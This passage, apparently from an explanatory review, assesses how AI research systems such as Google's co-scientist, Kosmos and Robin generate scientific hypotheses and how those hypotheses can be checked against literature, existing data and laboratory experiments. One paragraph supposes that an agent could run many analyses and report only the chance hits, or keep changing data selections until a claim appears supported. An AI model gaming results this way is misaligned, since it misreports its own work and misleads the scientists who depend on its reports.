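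The fish oil idea was new by this standard, because Woodcock and colleagues did not write about Raynaud's. Kostoff concedes in his chapter that the answer depends on whether the Raynaud's literature includes peripheral vascular disease, so he and Swanson agree on most of the facts and differ over the definition. Swanson's standard is easier to apply, but it counts a connection as new even if specialists think it too obvious to write down. Kostoff's standard can catch those cases if specialists are consulted, but almost any treatment will have some prior art if the disease category is broad enough. It is fair to say that nobody had published Swanson's proposal before he did, but that it was a short step from published work.

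Earlier work can also be worth rediscovering. Smalheiser and Torvik (2008), in *The Place of Literature-Based Discovery in Contemporary Scientific Practice*, used Arrowsmith to compare papers on microRNAs with papers on Alu elements, two sets with no papers in common. MicroRNAs are short molecules that reduce the output of particular genes, and Alu elements are stretches of DNA repeated throughout the human genome. One of the 100 highest-ranked linking terms, out of 1,428, led them to a neglected Russian study. It suggested that RNA copied from Alu elements might reduce the output of other genes, much as microRNAs do. MicroRNAs were discovered in mammals only after the study was published, and that discovery made its idea more plausible.

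Swanson would count this as a kind of discovery, but Smalheiser and Torvik could not fund an experiment. They emailed other scientists about two of their hypotheses and received either no reply or a short dismissal.

### The dispute over Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini models, has prompted similar arguments. The agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) say in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system produces "demonstrably novel" hypotheses, and they report laboratory tests of some of them.

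Gottweis and colleagues say that the system proposed new treatment targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Targets are parts of a cell that a drug could act on. The New Scientist article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics, who says the drugs it identified are already well known to reduce fibrosis. "There is nothing new here," he says. Google's claim is mainly about the targets and O'Reilly's is about the drugs, so both could be right. But if scientists already know that a drug reduces scarring, naming its target helps explain how the drug works without providing a new treatment.

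The better-known claim comes from microbiology. Pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs move between bacteria inside shells like those of viruses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached many different species. Their experiments had shown that cf-PICIs attach themselves to tails from a variety of viruses, which lets them enter a wider range of bacteria. Before publishing this, they asked the co-scientist the same question. Their paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, reports that the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer.

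The design protects well against one kind of leakage, because the answer had not been published. Horizons' *Large language models* explains that the team held the result back while a patent was pending. But New Scientist reports that the system was given the team's 2023 paper, which already described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés replied that the information had all been published in separate pieces, which the system put together.

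His reply describes literature-based discovery exactly as Swanson understood it, so the pieces having been published before is not an objection by itself. A stronger objection is that the co-scientist did not have to pick out the useful premises from millions of papers, which is the hardest part of open discovery. According to Horizons, the models received the research question along with the introduction and reference list that the scientists had written, and people who know the answer tend to cite the papers that lead to it.

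The match also involved only one question. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, tells Horizons that she isn't surprised an AI can combine existing information into new knowledge, but she calls Google's study "more of a showcase paper". Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses in Google's paper and in another published the same day "largely straightforward" proposals that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

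The scientists who used the system rate it more highly. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Costa says it could rule out dead ends and greatly speed up research. The forum discussion *sparks of original thought* quotes Penadés as saying that the system's four other hypotheses all made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That hypothesis is more likely to be new than the famous match, because the people who prepared the question had not thought of it. Being new to one expert team satisfies part of Kostoff's expert check, but it does not replace any of his searches.

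### How far experts agree with one another

Gottweis and colleagues also had experts score the co-scientist's proposals for 11 research goals that the experts had written in their own fields. On scales from 1 to 5, the proposals averaged 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, higher than those of three other AI models. The experts were told to judge novelty against the earlier publications they knew of, so a proposal could score high even if the same idea had already appeared in a paper they hadn't seen.

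The experts also ranked the four systems from 1 (best) to 4. The co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give every system an average of 2.5, and with 11 goals, chance could easily explain the difference. Gottweis and colleagues call the ratings subjective and say the study is too small for reliable conclusions. The rival models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison is also out of date.

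Xiong and colleagues selected 54 pairs of hypotheses that GPT-4o mini had written from the same background material, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis. Two experts, given the same information, chose the hypothesis in each pair that they thought more likely to be true. They agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices. They disagreed on the rest even though the two hypotheses in each pair differed greatly in support.

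The experts preferred the well-grounded hypothesis 59 percent of the time. Xiong and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but they appear to have counted the two experts' answers as 108 independent judgments. Both experts judged the same 54 pairs and mostly agreed, so their answers provide less evidence than that many independent judgments would, and chance could explain the preference. The experts were also giving opinions about hypotheses that nobody had tested.

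Experts probably agree less about more original ideas. Smalheiser and Torvik say it is "virtually impossible" for a group of scientists to agree on whether a truly new hypothesis is promising, because their interests and intuitions vary so much. They base this on their experience of working with scientists and did not measure it. They also argue that nobody should judge these predictions by whether they turn out to be true, since the method models what scientists have written rather than nature. That may be reasonable for a search tool, but an overseer choosing one experiment to fund needs to know which hypothesis is likely to be true.

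Experts who rate a whole proposal may also be judging how well it is written. Language models write fluently whether or not the idea is good, and an overconfident claim can read better than a careful one. The Kosmos audit reduced this risk by having scientists check individual statements against data and literature. Experts have less to look up when they judge novelty or promise, so testers could mix in proposals from humans, rewrite them all in the same plain style, and hide which came from a machine.

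## Checks in existing data: null models, patient records and genetics

Experts can judge whether an argument is reasonable, but data that bear directly on its conclusion may already exist. Hospitals record which patients took a drug and what happened to them, and laboratories deposit measurements of gene activity in public archives. Researchers can use these data to look for A and C in the same people or cells, which they cannot do with two separate sets of papers. This takes weeks, while an experiment or a trial may take years. But researchers who analyze enough data in enough ways will find apparent support for almost any claim.

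### Three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation

In the audit by Kosmos's developers, scientists could reproduce about 85 percent of the system's statements about data. But a reproducible correlation can still be no stronger than chance would produce. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested for this with three hypotheses that Kosmos had drawn from public data on how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and compared the result with a null model.

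Suppose an AI reports that the average activity of five genes predicts how cells respond to a treatment. To build a null model, an auditor draws five other genes at random from the same dataset, averages them in the same way and calculates the correlation again. After 10,000 repeats, the auditor knows what five arbitrary genes typically achieve in these cells. The result is an empirical p-value:

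empirical p = (random sets that do at least as well as the AI's set) / (all random sets)

A value of 0.01 means that one random set in 100 did at least as well as the AI's set. The random sets must be the same size as the AI's, because an average of five genes behaves differently from a single gene.

The protein p53 switches on protective genes when DNA is damaged. Kosmos's first hypothesis was that a cell line's capacity to deal with DNA damage before irradiation predicts how strongly p53 responds afterwards. Nusrat and Nusrat measured capacity by the activity of the five genes Kosmos had named, and the response by nine genes that p53 controls. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, so lines with more capacity tended to respond slightly less. Of the random five-gene sets, 75.6 percent had a correlation at least that strong, whether positive or negative. Nusrat and Nusrat conclude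 that the hypothesis is refuted.

That is too strong, because four cell lines could hardly have given any other result. The correlation they used depends only on how the lines rank, and four lines can rank in only 24 orders. Eighteen of these (75 percent) give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction, almost exactly how often the random genes did. Even a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance in two of the 24 orders, or 8 percent of the time, and so miss the usual 5 percent threshold. The data could neither support nor refute the hypothesis, so Kosmos should not have presented it as a discovery.

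The data for the second hypothesis came from 16 breast cancer cell lines, measured without radiation and 24 hours after a dose. Kosmos had picked two genes, OGT and CDO1, whose activity before radiation was supposed to predict how strongly other genes would respond to it. OGT's correlation with the response of a group of genes that radiation suppresses was 0.23, and 34.1 percent of random genes did as well. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response of a group that radiation activates, which only 0.39 percent of random genes matched (p = 0.0039). Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

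Kosmos named CDO1 after analysing these 16 lines, so the p-value is less convincing than if it had named the gene beforehand. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 did as well as CDO1, so a search through all of them would have found plenty of candidates. The chance that at least one gene would look this good by luck is about 4 percent if Kosmos compared ten genes and 54 percent if it compared 200. Nusrat and Nusrat do not report how many it compared. They suggest that papers on metabolism and stress may have guided it to CDO1, in which case the number could be small.

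Cancer subtype may also be a confounder. The response that CDO1 predicted was typical of "basal-like" cell lines, which represent one subtype of breast cancer. If those lines also tend to have active CDO1, the subtype could explain the correlation even if CDO1 has no effect on the response.

The third hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour predicts how soon the cancer returns. Kosmos proposed this for 248 men who had received radiotherapy and hormone-blocking treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat compared these 12 genes with 5,000 random sets of 12 genes on two measures.

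The first measure, concordance, is the probability that the higher-scoring of two patients relapses first. Guessing gives 0.5. The signature scored 0.613, which only 1.66 percent of random sets matched (p = 0.0166). The second measure, the hazard ratio, is the factor by which the relapse rate rises for each extra unit of score. It was 2.46, but 37 percent of random sets had an effect at least as large (p = 0.37). Nusrat and Nusrat therefore call the result ambiguous.

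Part of this disagreement may come from the units. If 12 random genes barely differ between patients, the patients' scores lie close together, so one unit is an enormous difference and the hazard ratio per unit can be very large by chance. The audit describes no step that puts the scores on a common scale, so concordance is probably the better guide. But if Kosmos chose its 12 genes because they predicted relapse in these same men, concordance is biased in its favour, since the random sets weren't chosen that way. The signature may also reflect something already known, such as how fast a tumour's cells are dividing. Many genes reflect this, and Nusrat and Nusrat cite earlier work in which most random signatures were associated with survival in breast cancer.

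They acknowledge that reusing Kosmos's data is a limitation and a proper test would need an independent dataset or an experiment. They also accept that genes are not interchangeable, because those in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together. An average of five related genes may therefore vary more than an average of five random ones.

The audit reports five empirical p-values. The Bonferroni correction, a simple way to allow for multiple tests, multiplies each by five. CDO1's p-value then becomes about 0.02, still below the 5 percent threshold, but the p-value for the signature's concordance rises to 0.08 and no longer passes. Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right, but the audit does show that someone can test such a claim with only public data and fairly simple code.

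### Testing a connection in patient records

If an AI system proposes that a drug helps with a disease, researchers can check patient records to see whether patients who took the drug did better than those who didn't. This comparison can be biased because the two groups differ in other ways, and often the patients who took the drug were sicker to begin with. To limit this bias, researchers can use trial emulation, in which they describe the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitate it as closely as the records allow.

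For flecainide, the plan might cover people who had a heart attack in the past two years and have frequent extra heartbeats. Researchers would compare those who start flecainide with those who start another heart-rhythm drug, because in both groups a doctor had decided the patient needed treatment. They would follow everyone from the day of the first prescription and count deaths over a fixed period.

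Assigning patients to groups based on what happens after follow-up starts can bias the result. If a researcher defines flecainide users as people who took it for at least six months, anyone who started the drug and died in the second month counts as a non-user. Flecainide then appears to save lives even if it does nothing. An emulated trial avoids this by assigning patients to groups on the first day, as a real trial would.

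Patients in these records were not randomly assigned to drugs, so researchers adjust for confounders by comparing patients who are alike in age, kidney function and anything else that might affect both the choice of drug and the outcome. Adjusting for the wrong variable, such as a mediator (a variable on the causal path from A to C), can make the estimate worse. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients whose pressure is equal after treatment hides the benefit.

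A collider, a common effect of two things, causes a different problem. Suppose a drug's side effects put some people in hospital and a disease puts others there. Hospital patients who don't take the drug must have been admitted for some other reason, which will often be the disease. Among hospital patients, the drug will therefore seem to protect against the disease even if it has no effect on it.

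A negative control can reveal confounding that remains after adjustment. The researcher repeats the analysis with an outcome that the treatment could not plausibly affect. If people who take fish oil have fewer Raynaud's attacks but also fewer traffic accidents, they are probably more cautious or better off, which may also explain the difference in attacks. No difference in accidents would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a confounder such as living in a warm climate could affect the attacks alone.

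Another approach uses each group's own past. Rodgers, Dennis and colleagues, in *Prior event rate ratio adjustment produced estimates consistent with randomized trial*, applied it to the side effects of a diabetes treatment. The basic calculation is

adjusted ratio = (ratio of event rates after treatment starts) / (ratio of event rates before)

If patients had 1.5 times as many infections as the comparison group before receiving a drug and 1.8 times as many afterwards, the adjusted ratio is 1.8 divided by 1.5, or 1.2. The drug therefore appears to raise the infection rate by 20 percent, not 80. This adjustment can remove confounding by factors that nobody recorded.

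Rodgers and colleagues' estimates agreed with a trial, but they warn that the method needs strong assumptions, including that the underlying difference between the groups stays the same over time. This assumption would be doubtful for Raynaud's, because people may start taking fish oil when their attacks are unusually bad, and the attacks may then ease anyway. The method also cannot test whether flecainide causes deaths, because nobody in either group had died before treatment.

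Checks in patient records occasionally give something close to a success rate. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a review, describes a project by Jeong and colleagues that used a language model to search 160,321 abstracts for harmful drug interactions. The search produced 111 candidate interactions, in which one drug may change how the body handles another and so cause a severe reaction. Analysis of two sets of patient records, covering about 3.18 million and 239,000 people, supported 17 of the 111, or 15 percent. Nine of the 17 were missing from DrugBank, a standard reference database.

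The other 94 interactions may include real ones that are too rare to detect, and some of the 17 may be false, so 15 percent is not the share that are real. If none of the 111 were real, about five or six would still pass a single test at the 5 percent level, though far fewer would pass in both sets of records. For one of the 17, methadone with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, the odds of dangerously slow breathing were 35.8 times as high. An effect that large may arise partly because some patients who receive both drugs will already be seriously ill.

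### Searching the literature for confounders

To choose confounders, researchers need to know what affects both the drug's use and the outcome, and much of that knowledge is scattered through published papers. Malec, Gottlieb and colleagues (2018), in *Using the Literature to Construct Causal Models for Pharmacovigilance*, used literature-based discovery methods to find it. Their program looked for conditions that a drug treats and that also cause the suspected side effect. One result for the diabetes drug acarbose and heart attacks was "metabolic disorder".

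If acarbose treats metabolic disorders and these disorders cause heart attacks, an ordinary ABC program might propose that acarbose prevents heart attacks. Malec and colleagues used the same two premises to explain why people on acarbose might have more heart attacks than other people even if the drug is harmless, since doctors give it to patients already at risk. Both conclusions could be correct, in which case the confounding would hide a real benefit.

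The test used about 2.2 million records from 364,000 outpatients in the Houston area. The answer key contained 399 pairs, each linking a drug to one of four harms: kidney injury, liver injury, bleeding in the gut or a heart attack. Some pairs were known side effects, and the rest were negative controls, with no evidence that the drug causes the harm. Of the 2,124 confounders the program proposed, 90 percent were linked to both the drug and the harm in the records.

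The program then adjusted for all 31 combinations of up to five confounders and scored each drug-harm pair by how often the link remained. This raised the probability of ranking a real side effect above a negative control by about 0.07, compared with no adjustment. The method did best for bleeding and kidney injury, where the unadjusted records already contained some signal. It barely helped with heart attacks and liver injury.

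A later version, *Using computable knowledge mined from the literature to elucidate confounders* (Malec, 2020), reports a probability of 0.628 after adjusting for ten confounders from the literature. A simple measure of association scored 0.507, about the same as guessing. The 95 percent intervals overlap slightly (0.556–0.720 and 0.431–0.583), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A score of 0.628 is an improvement, but the check is still weak. If scores for real side effects and for controls both follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off could pass about 59 percent of the real ones and 41 percent of the controls. Passing would then multiply the odds that a candidate is true by about 1.4, compared with 16 for the good test imagined earlier. A raw association in patient notes is therefore very weak evidence, though better records and a more careful emulation of a trial should do better.

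Confounders are also hard for programs to distinguish from mediators. *CausalKnowledgeTrace* (Upadhayaya, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds a network of causes from relations that SemRep extracted. For high blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease, the largest network had 866 variables and 1,442 relations, from which the tool picked out 39 confounders, 11 mediators and 3 colliders.

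Inflammation and ischemia (a poor blood supply) appear among both the main confounders and the mediators. This may be accurate, since a poor blood supply could contribute to high blood pressure and also result from it. But it leaves a researcher with conflicting instructions, because one should adjust for confounders and not for mediators. Dates can settle some of these cases, since ischemia that a doctor recorded before the high blood pressure began cannot be a result of it.

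Upadhayaya and colleagues support their results by noting that the medical literature already recognises many of these variables as confounders or mediators. That is a weak test, because the network came from the same literature. Such tools are most useful for giving a specialist a list of candidate variables, and the specialist still has to decide which to adjust for.

### Genetic variants as a natural experiment

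Mendelian randomization uses genes in place of random assignment. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random. People who inherit a variant that raises a certain protein therefore resemble a trial group that has received slightly more of that protein since conception. If they have less of a disease, the protein may protect against it. With one variant, the estimate is

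effect of protein on outcome = (effect of variant on outcome) / (effect of variant on protein)

If each copy of the variant raises the protein by 0.5 units and lowers a measure of scarring by 0.1, the estimated effect of one unit of protein on that measure is −0.2. The two effects can come from studies of different people, so the method suits a connection that nobody has studied in a single group.

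This method depends on three assumptions. First, the variant must affect the protein. Second, nothing may influence both who carries the variant and who gets the disease, as ancestry does when both are more common in one group. Third, the variant must affect the disease only through the protein. This last assumption resembles the earlier condition that every causal route from A to C must pass through B, and it is often the hardest to verify because a single variant can alter several proteins.

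In one run, Kosmos used this method to look for blood proteins that influence fibrosis (scarring) of the heart muscle. Mitchener and colleagues gave it two public sets of results, one linking genetic variants to protein levels in the blood and the other linking variants to T1, a measurement from heart scans. Kosmos's strongest result was for SOD2, an enzyme that helps protect cells against reactive forms of oxygen. People with genetically higher levels of SOD2 had lower T1, with an estimated effect of −0.231, compared with −0.258 in a human analysis.

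Chance is an unlikely explanation. The significance threshold was p = 0.0000352, which is 0.05 divided by about 1,420, so the analysis must have covered roughly that many proteins. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 71 of them would have passed by chance. Thirty-two proteins passed the stricter threshold, and the p-value for SOD2 was far below it, at about 4 in 10 trillion.

The human analysis also found 32 proteins, and 31 were the same. This shows that Kosmos did the main calculation competently, but it is only weak evidence that SOD2 protects the heart, because both analyses used the same data. Kosmos also had instructions on which software packages to use. If a variant near the SOD2 gene also affects the heart by another route, both estimates are wrong in the same way.

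A further step, colocalization, tests whether the same variant underlies both the protein level and the scan result. Without it, two neighbouring variants that people usually inherit together could create a false link. Kosmos's first attempt failed because of data-handling errors, and it switched to a related method without fixing them. Kosmos and the human analysts both eventually estimated the probability of a shared variant at above 99.9 percent. However, even a shared variant could affect the protein and the heart separately.

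Kosmos also proposed a mechanism in which a variant in the SOD2 gene disrupts a site where a particular microRNA attaches. Mitchener and colleagues checked databases of predicted attachment sites and found no site for that microRNA at that position.

T1 rises with fibrosis, but it also rises when the heart muscle is swollen with fluid, so the result may not be about scarring. The protein data came from blood, whereas most of the evidence on SOD2 concerns what it does inside mouse cells. A small lifelong difference in a protein may also have effects that a drug given at age 60 would not. An earlier study had already reported a correlation between SOD2 and fibrosis, so the new part of the claim is that SOD2 is a cause. The genetic analysis alone does not establish this, but the claim is plausible enough to justify the laboratory experiments that Mitchener and colleagues said were under way.

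### When thousands of people run the same check

Ready-made software and public data have made such analyses so easy that journals now receive them in large numbers. One popular source is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans every two years and records hundreds of variables. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to link one factor to one health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

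These papers covered 169 factors and 138 conditions, which could form 23,322 pairs. Testing every pair at the 5 percent level, without correcting for the number of tests, would produce about 1,170 significant results even if no factor were connected with any condition. Researchers who published only those results could produce many papers reporting false connections.

To see how much correcting for multiple tests would change the results, Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 papers that linked a factor to depression as one study with 28 tests. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which aims to limit the share of false findings among the results that pass and allows for related tests. In effect, a result needed a p-value below about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

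Thirteen of the 28 links survived the correction, including those with poor dental health, blood cadmium and inflammatory bowel disease. The 15 that failed included vitamin D, blood pressure and the Mediterranean diet. Physical activity was in both groups, because one paper's result survived and another's did not. The true number of tests was probably much higher than 28, though nobody knows how many analyses went unpublished. Correcting for all of them could remove more links. The links that survived could still be due to confounding or reverse causation. For example, depression may lead people to neglect their teeth, and a survey that questions each person only once cannot show whether the depression or the dental problems came first.

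Analysts can also choose which years to include. Suchak and colleagues found that ten of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation used only some of the available years. Two linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020. An analyst with ten consecutive surveys can choose from 55 unbroken runs of years, and selecting by age or sex adds more options. Some of these choices may have innocent reasons, but the papers did not give any.

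Later counts are much larger. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health data sources and found nine for which the number of papers had suddenly grown beyond the earlier trend. Papers using those nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than the trend predicted. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) explain much of the growth, though a count of papers cannot prove this or show which ones are poor. Mendelian randomization papers have surged similarly. Among papers using FinnGen, a Finnish genetic database, the share with "causal" in the title rose from 17 to 31 percent over the same three years.

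The surge directly affects literature-based discovery, which uses these papers as premises. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that repeated one another, covering only 156 pairs of factor and outcome. Three of them reported that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. Another team had shown that this link disappears in NHANES after adjustment for diet quality and for whether people can afford enough food. Yet the three papers had 30 citations in total, while the more careful study had two.

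A program that counts papers would find three in favour of the vitamin D link and one against. An earlier section described evidence that a premise is more reliable when separate teams support it, but these teams all used the same data. Anyone checking a premise therefore needs to count datasets as well as teams. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, advises reviewers to watch for formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, missing corrections for multiple tests and studies without preregistered plans.

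An AI agent can create the same problem within a single run. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos performs an average of 166 data-analysis tasks per run. If each task included one test at the 5 percent level and there were no real effects, about eight tests would still look like discoveries, and the final report might describe only those eight. Readers would need to know about the other 158 to interpret them. The number of tests matters just as much when the agent is checking someone else's proposal, because it can keep changing which patients, years or confounders it includes until the results support the proposal.

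Genetics once produced many findings that other teams could not reproduce. According to Spick and colleagues, the remedies included much stricter thresholds, combined analyses of many studies and plans registered in advance. For a single proposed connection, the simplest protection is to settle the analysis first and then run it once on data not used to produce the claim. Suchak and colleagues note that such a test may not need to be corrected for all the earlier tests. For CDO1, this would mean measuring the gene in breast cancer cell lines that Kosmos has never analysed. A chance correlation would pass this test at the 5 percent level only one time in 20.

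## Laboratory tests of proposed connections

Existing data can be used to test a proposed connection only if somebody has already made the right measurements. An experiment produces new measurements, so an AI system cannot have picked its proposal to fit them. Researchers also decide which cells or animals receive a drug, which removes most of the confounding that affects patient records. But bench work is slow and expensive, so laboratories test only a handful of proposals, and people usually choose which ones.

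### The first cases

Jonathan Wren, who built the network of 112,805 medical objects, ran one early test with his colleagues. In 2004, they reported that a program had linked chlorpromazine, an old antipsychotic drug, to cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. They gave mice a drug that enlarges the heart, and the hearts of mice that also received chlorpromazine grew less. The experiment had a proper control and is evidence about chlorpromazine, but it tested only one candidate from a very long list, so it provides hardly any evidence about how reliable the program is.

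A decade later, IBM and Baylor College of Medicine presented KnIT, a program that looked for kinases acting on p53, the protein that responds to DNA damage. Kinases are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them. KnIT ranked them by how closely the papers about each one resembled papers about kinases already known to act on p53. Follow-up experiments, published in 2018, pointed to six likely p53 kinases, and the team studied one of them, NEK2, in detail. KnIT's search was much easier than one that starts from every term in the literature. Humans have only about 500 kinases, and several were already known to act on p53, so even a kinase chosen at random had an unusually high chance of being one that does.

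Also in 2014, *Simulation of Swanson's Literature-Based Discovery* reported that anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes, slowed the growth of stomach cancer cells in a dish. According to its introduction, an ABC argument strongly suggests that A causes C. Such an argument is much weaker evidence than that, which is a good reason to do the experiment.

### Twelve drug pairs, all of them tested

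In most later cases, too, someone chose only a few proposals to test. An exception is *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, in which Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) tested all 12 drug pairs proposed by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They had asked it for pairs of drugs that would together harm MCF7, a widely used line of breast cancer cells, but spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells. None of the 12 pairs included a cancer drug, and the researchers could not find any of the pairs in the cancer literature.

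The researchers gave each drug pair a synergy score, which measures how far the combined effect exceeds that of the better drug alone. GPT-4 also chose the controls: two pairs of standard breast cancer drugs expected to do well and two pairs of harmless drugs expected to do badly. Five of the 12 proposed pairs had a positive score, and three scored higher than both standard pairs. The highest score was 4.83, for itraconazole, an antifungal, combined with atenolol, a blood pressure drug.

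The standard pairs' scores were not hard to beat. One pair scored 1.02, and the other, fulvestrant with palbociclib, scored −2.59, lower than four of the seven proposed pairs that failed. Doctors treat breast cancer with that combination, so the score is a poor guide to which pairs help patients.

Some of GPT-4's reasons could not have applied to cells in a dish. It suggested that cimetidine might strengthen the effect of disulfiram on the cancer cells by reducing stomach acid. There is no stomach acid in the dish, and the pair scored −3.06. It also suggested that furosemide might strengthen mebendazole by reducing sodium reabsorption, which furosemide does in the kidney. That reason could not have applied in the dish either, but the pair scored 0.72. A positive experiment supports the proposed connection but not necessarily the argument for it, and a scientist would use that argument to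 decide what to try next.

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of its four new suggestions scored above zero, the highest at 1.81. The summary showed which drugs harmed the cells, so the second round was easier. The researchers also retested three of the successful pairs from the first round, and all three scored above zero again.

### Leukaemia drugs from the AI co-scientist

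Google's AI co-scientist proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) reports that a panel of experts selected the most promising hypotheses, and that three of the five drugs tested in the laboratory acted against leukaemia cells. Google's researchers say that some did so at concentrations doctors could use in patients. Some experts dispute the co-scientist's claims to novelty.

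*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses this case to show how a claim can go beyond its evidence. The experiments justify saying that the co-scientist generated candidates and that some of those the experts selected acted against particular lines of leukaemia cells in a dish, but not that it discovered new leukaemia treatments.

Many drugs will harm cancer cells in a dish, so three out of five may be less impressive than it sounds. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues also tested their drugs singly, and 12 of the 18 that were not controls harmed the breast cancer cells, although none is a cancer drug. Six did so without the highest dose, which they call quite high. If one in three arbitrary drugs harms a given line of cancer cells, the chance that at least three of five would do so is about 21 percent. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different cells and different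 standards, and GPT-4 had picked the 18 drugs as likely candidates. Without a figure for arbitrary drugs on the same leukaemia cells, there is no way to tell how much of the result is due to the co-scientist.

### A test on miniature livers

The co-scientist's work on liver fibrosis used a more demanding test. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe growing organoids, tiny clumps of tissue containing several kinds of liver cell, from human stem cells. A protein called TGFβ makes the organoids produce the thick collagen fibres of a scarred liver. The stem cells carried an added gene that makes collagen-producing cells glow, so the researchers could follow the scarring under a microscope over several days. They also used a stain to check whether a drug was killing cells.

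The researchers asked the co-scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the genes themselves. It suggested blocking HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4, three kinds of protein involved in such changes. Gary Peltz of Stanford, one of the researchers, chose two others, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, from his own reading. The controls were untreated organoids and organoids that received TGFβ alone.

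Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented the scarring without poisoning the cells, as did all three BRD4 blockers tested. The DNMT1 blocker did not reduce scarring and was toxic. Drugs against two of the co-scientist's three proposed targets therefore worked, while drugs against Peltz's two targets did not.

Apart from the two successes, only three of the 25 drugs the researchers tested had a clear effect, and they already knew those three were active. This makes two successes in three more impressive than a similar rate at killing cancer cells. But vorinostat was already a fairly likely candidate, because earlier studies had found that it made the scar-forming cells less active in a dish and reduced liver fibrosis in rodents.

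Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91 percent of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". TGFβ had changed how tightly the cells packed the DNA around 636 genes, and vorinostat cut the number of these changes, not the amount of scarring, by 91 percent. The BRD4 blocker cut the number of changes by only 43 percent and still prevented the scarring, so this figure is a poor measure of how well a drug works.

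### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin is a group of AI agents from FutureHouse, a research organisation. Its developers applied it to dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. A layer of cells behind the retina engulfs the waste shed by the light-sensing cells, but does so less well in patients with the disease. Robin searched 151 papers and proposed looking for drugs that increase this engulfing. It then searched about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs.

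Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that a language model ranked the 30 proposed drugs by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers tested the top five. They gave each drug to a line of human retinal cells for an hour, then added beads that glow when swallowed by a cell, and measured the glow three hours later. Control cells received only the solvent. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more beads.

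Robin was given these results and proposed a second list, from which the researchers tested ten drugs. The most effective was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma. This was not an independent success, because the first results had already shown that one ROCK blocker worked. The first round itself partly confirmed a published premise, since one of the papers behind the first proposal had already shown that Y-27632 increases engulfing in human retinal cells.

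The size of the effect is uncertain. Robin's data-analysis agent calculated that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysing the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The human also subtracted background light, but there was too little of it to explain the difference. Analysts must decide which signals come from single living cells, and those decisions can change the result. It is also doubtful that ripasudil works better than Y-27632, because the researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

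The researchers also fed the cells beads made from *E. coli* bacteria, because those were available, instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested. The cells engulf such fragments in the eye. A drug that makes the cells engulf the beads faster may well help them engulf the fragments too, but the experiment did not test this.

Even the number of drugs tested is unclear. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, gives ten for the first round, whereas Ghareeb and colleagues give five. Ghareeb and colleagues list 21 compounds in their methods and used two of them in combination, which makes 20 treatments. That total fits ten in each round better than five in the first and ten in the second.

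*Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, the same day as the co-scientist paper. In an update, Rodriques and colleagues say the published version adds tests on cells taken from human retinas, which behave more like cells in the eye than a long-established cell line does. They also propose a second drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock and has never been used in people.

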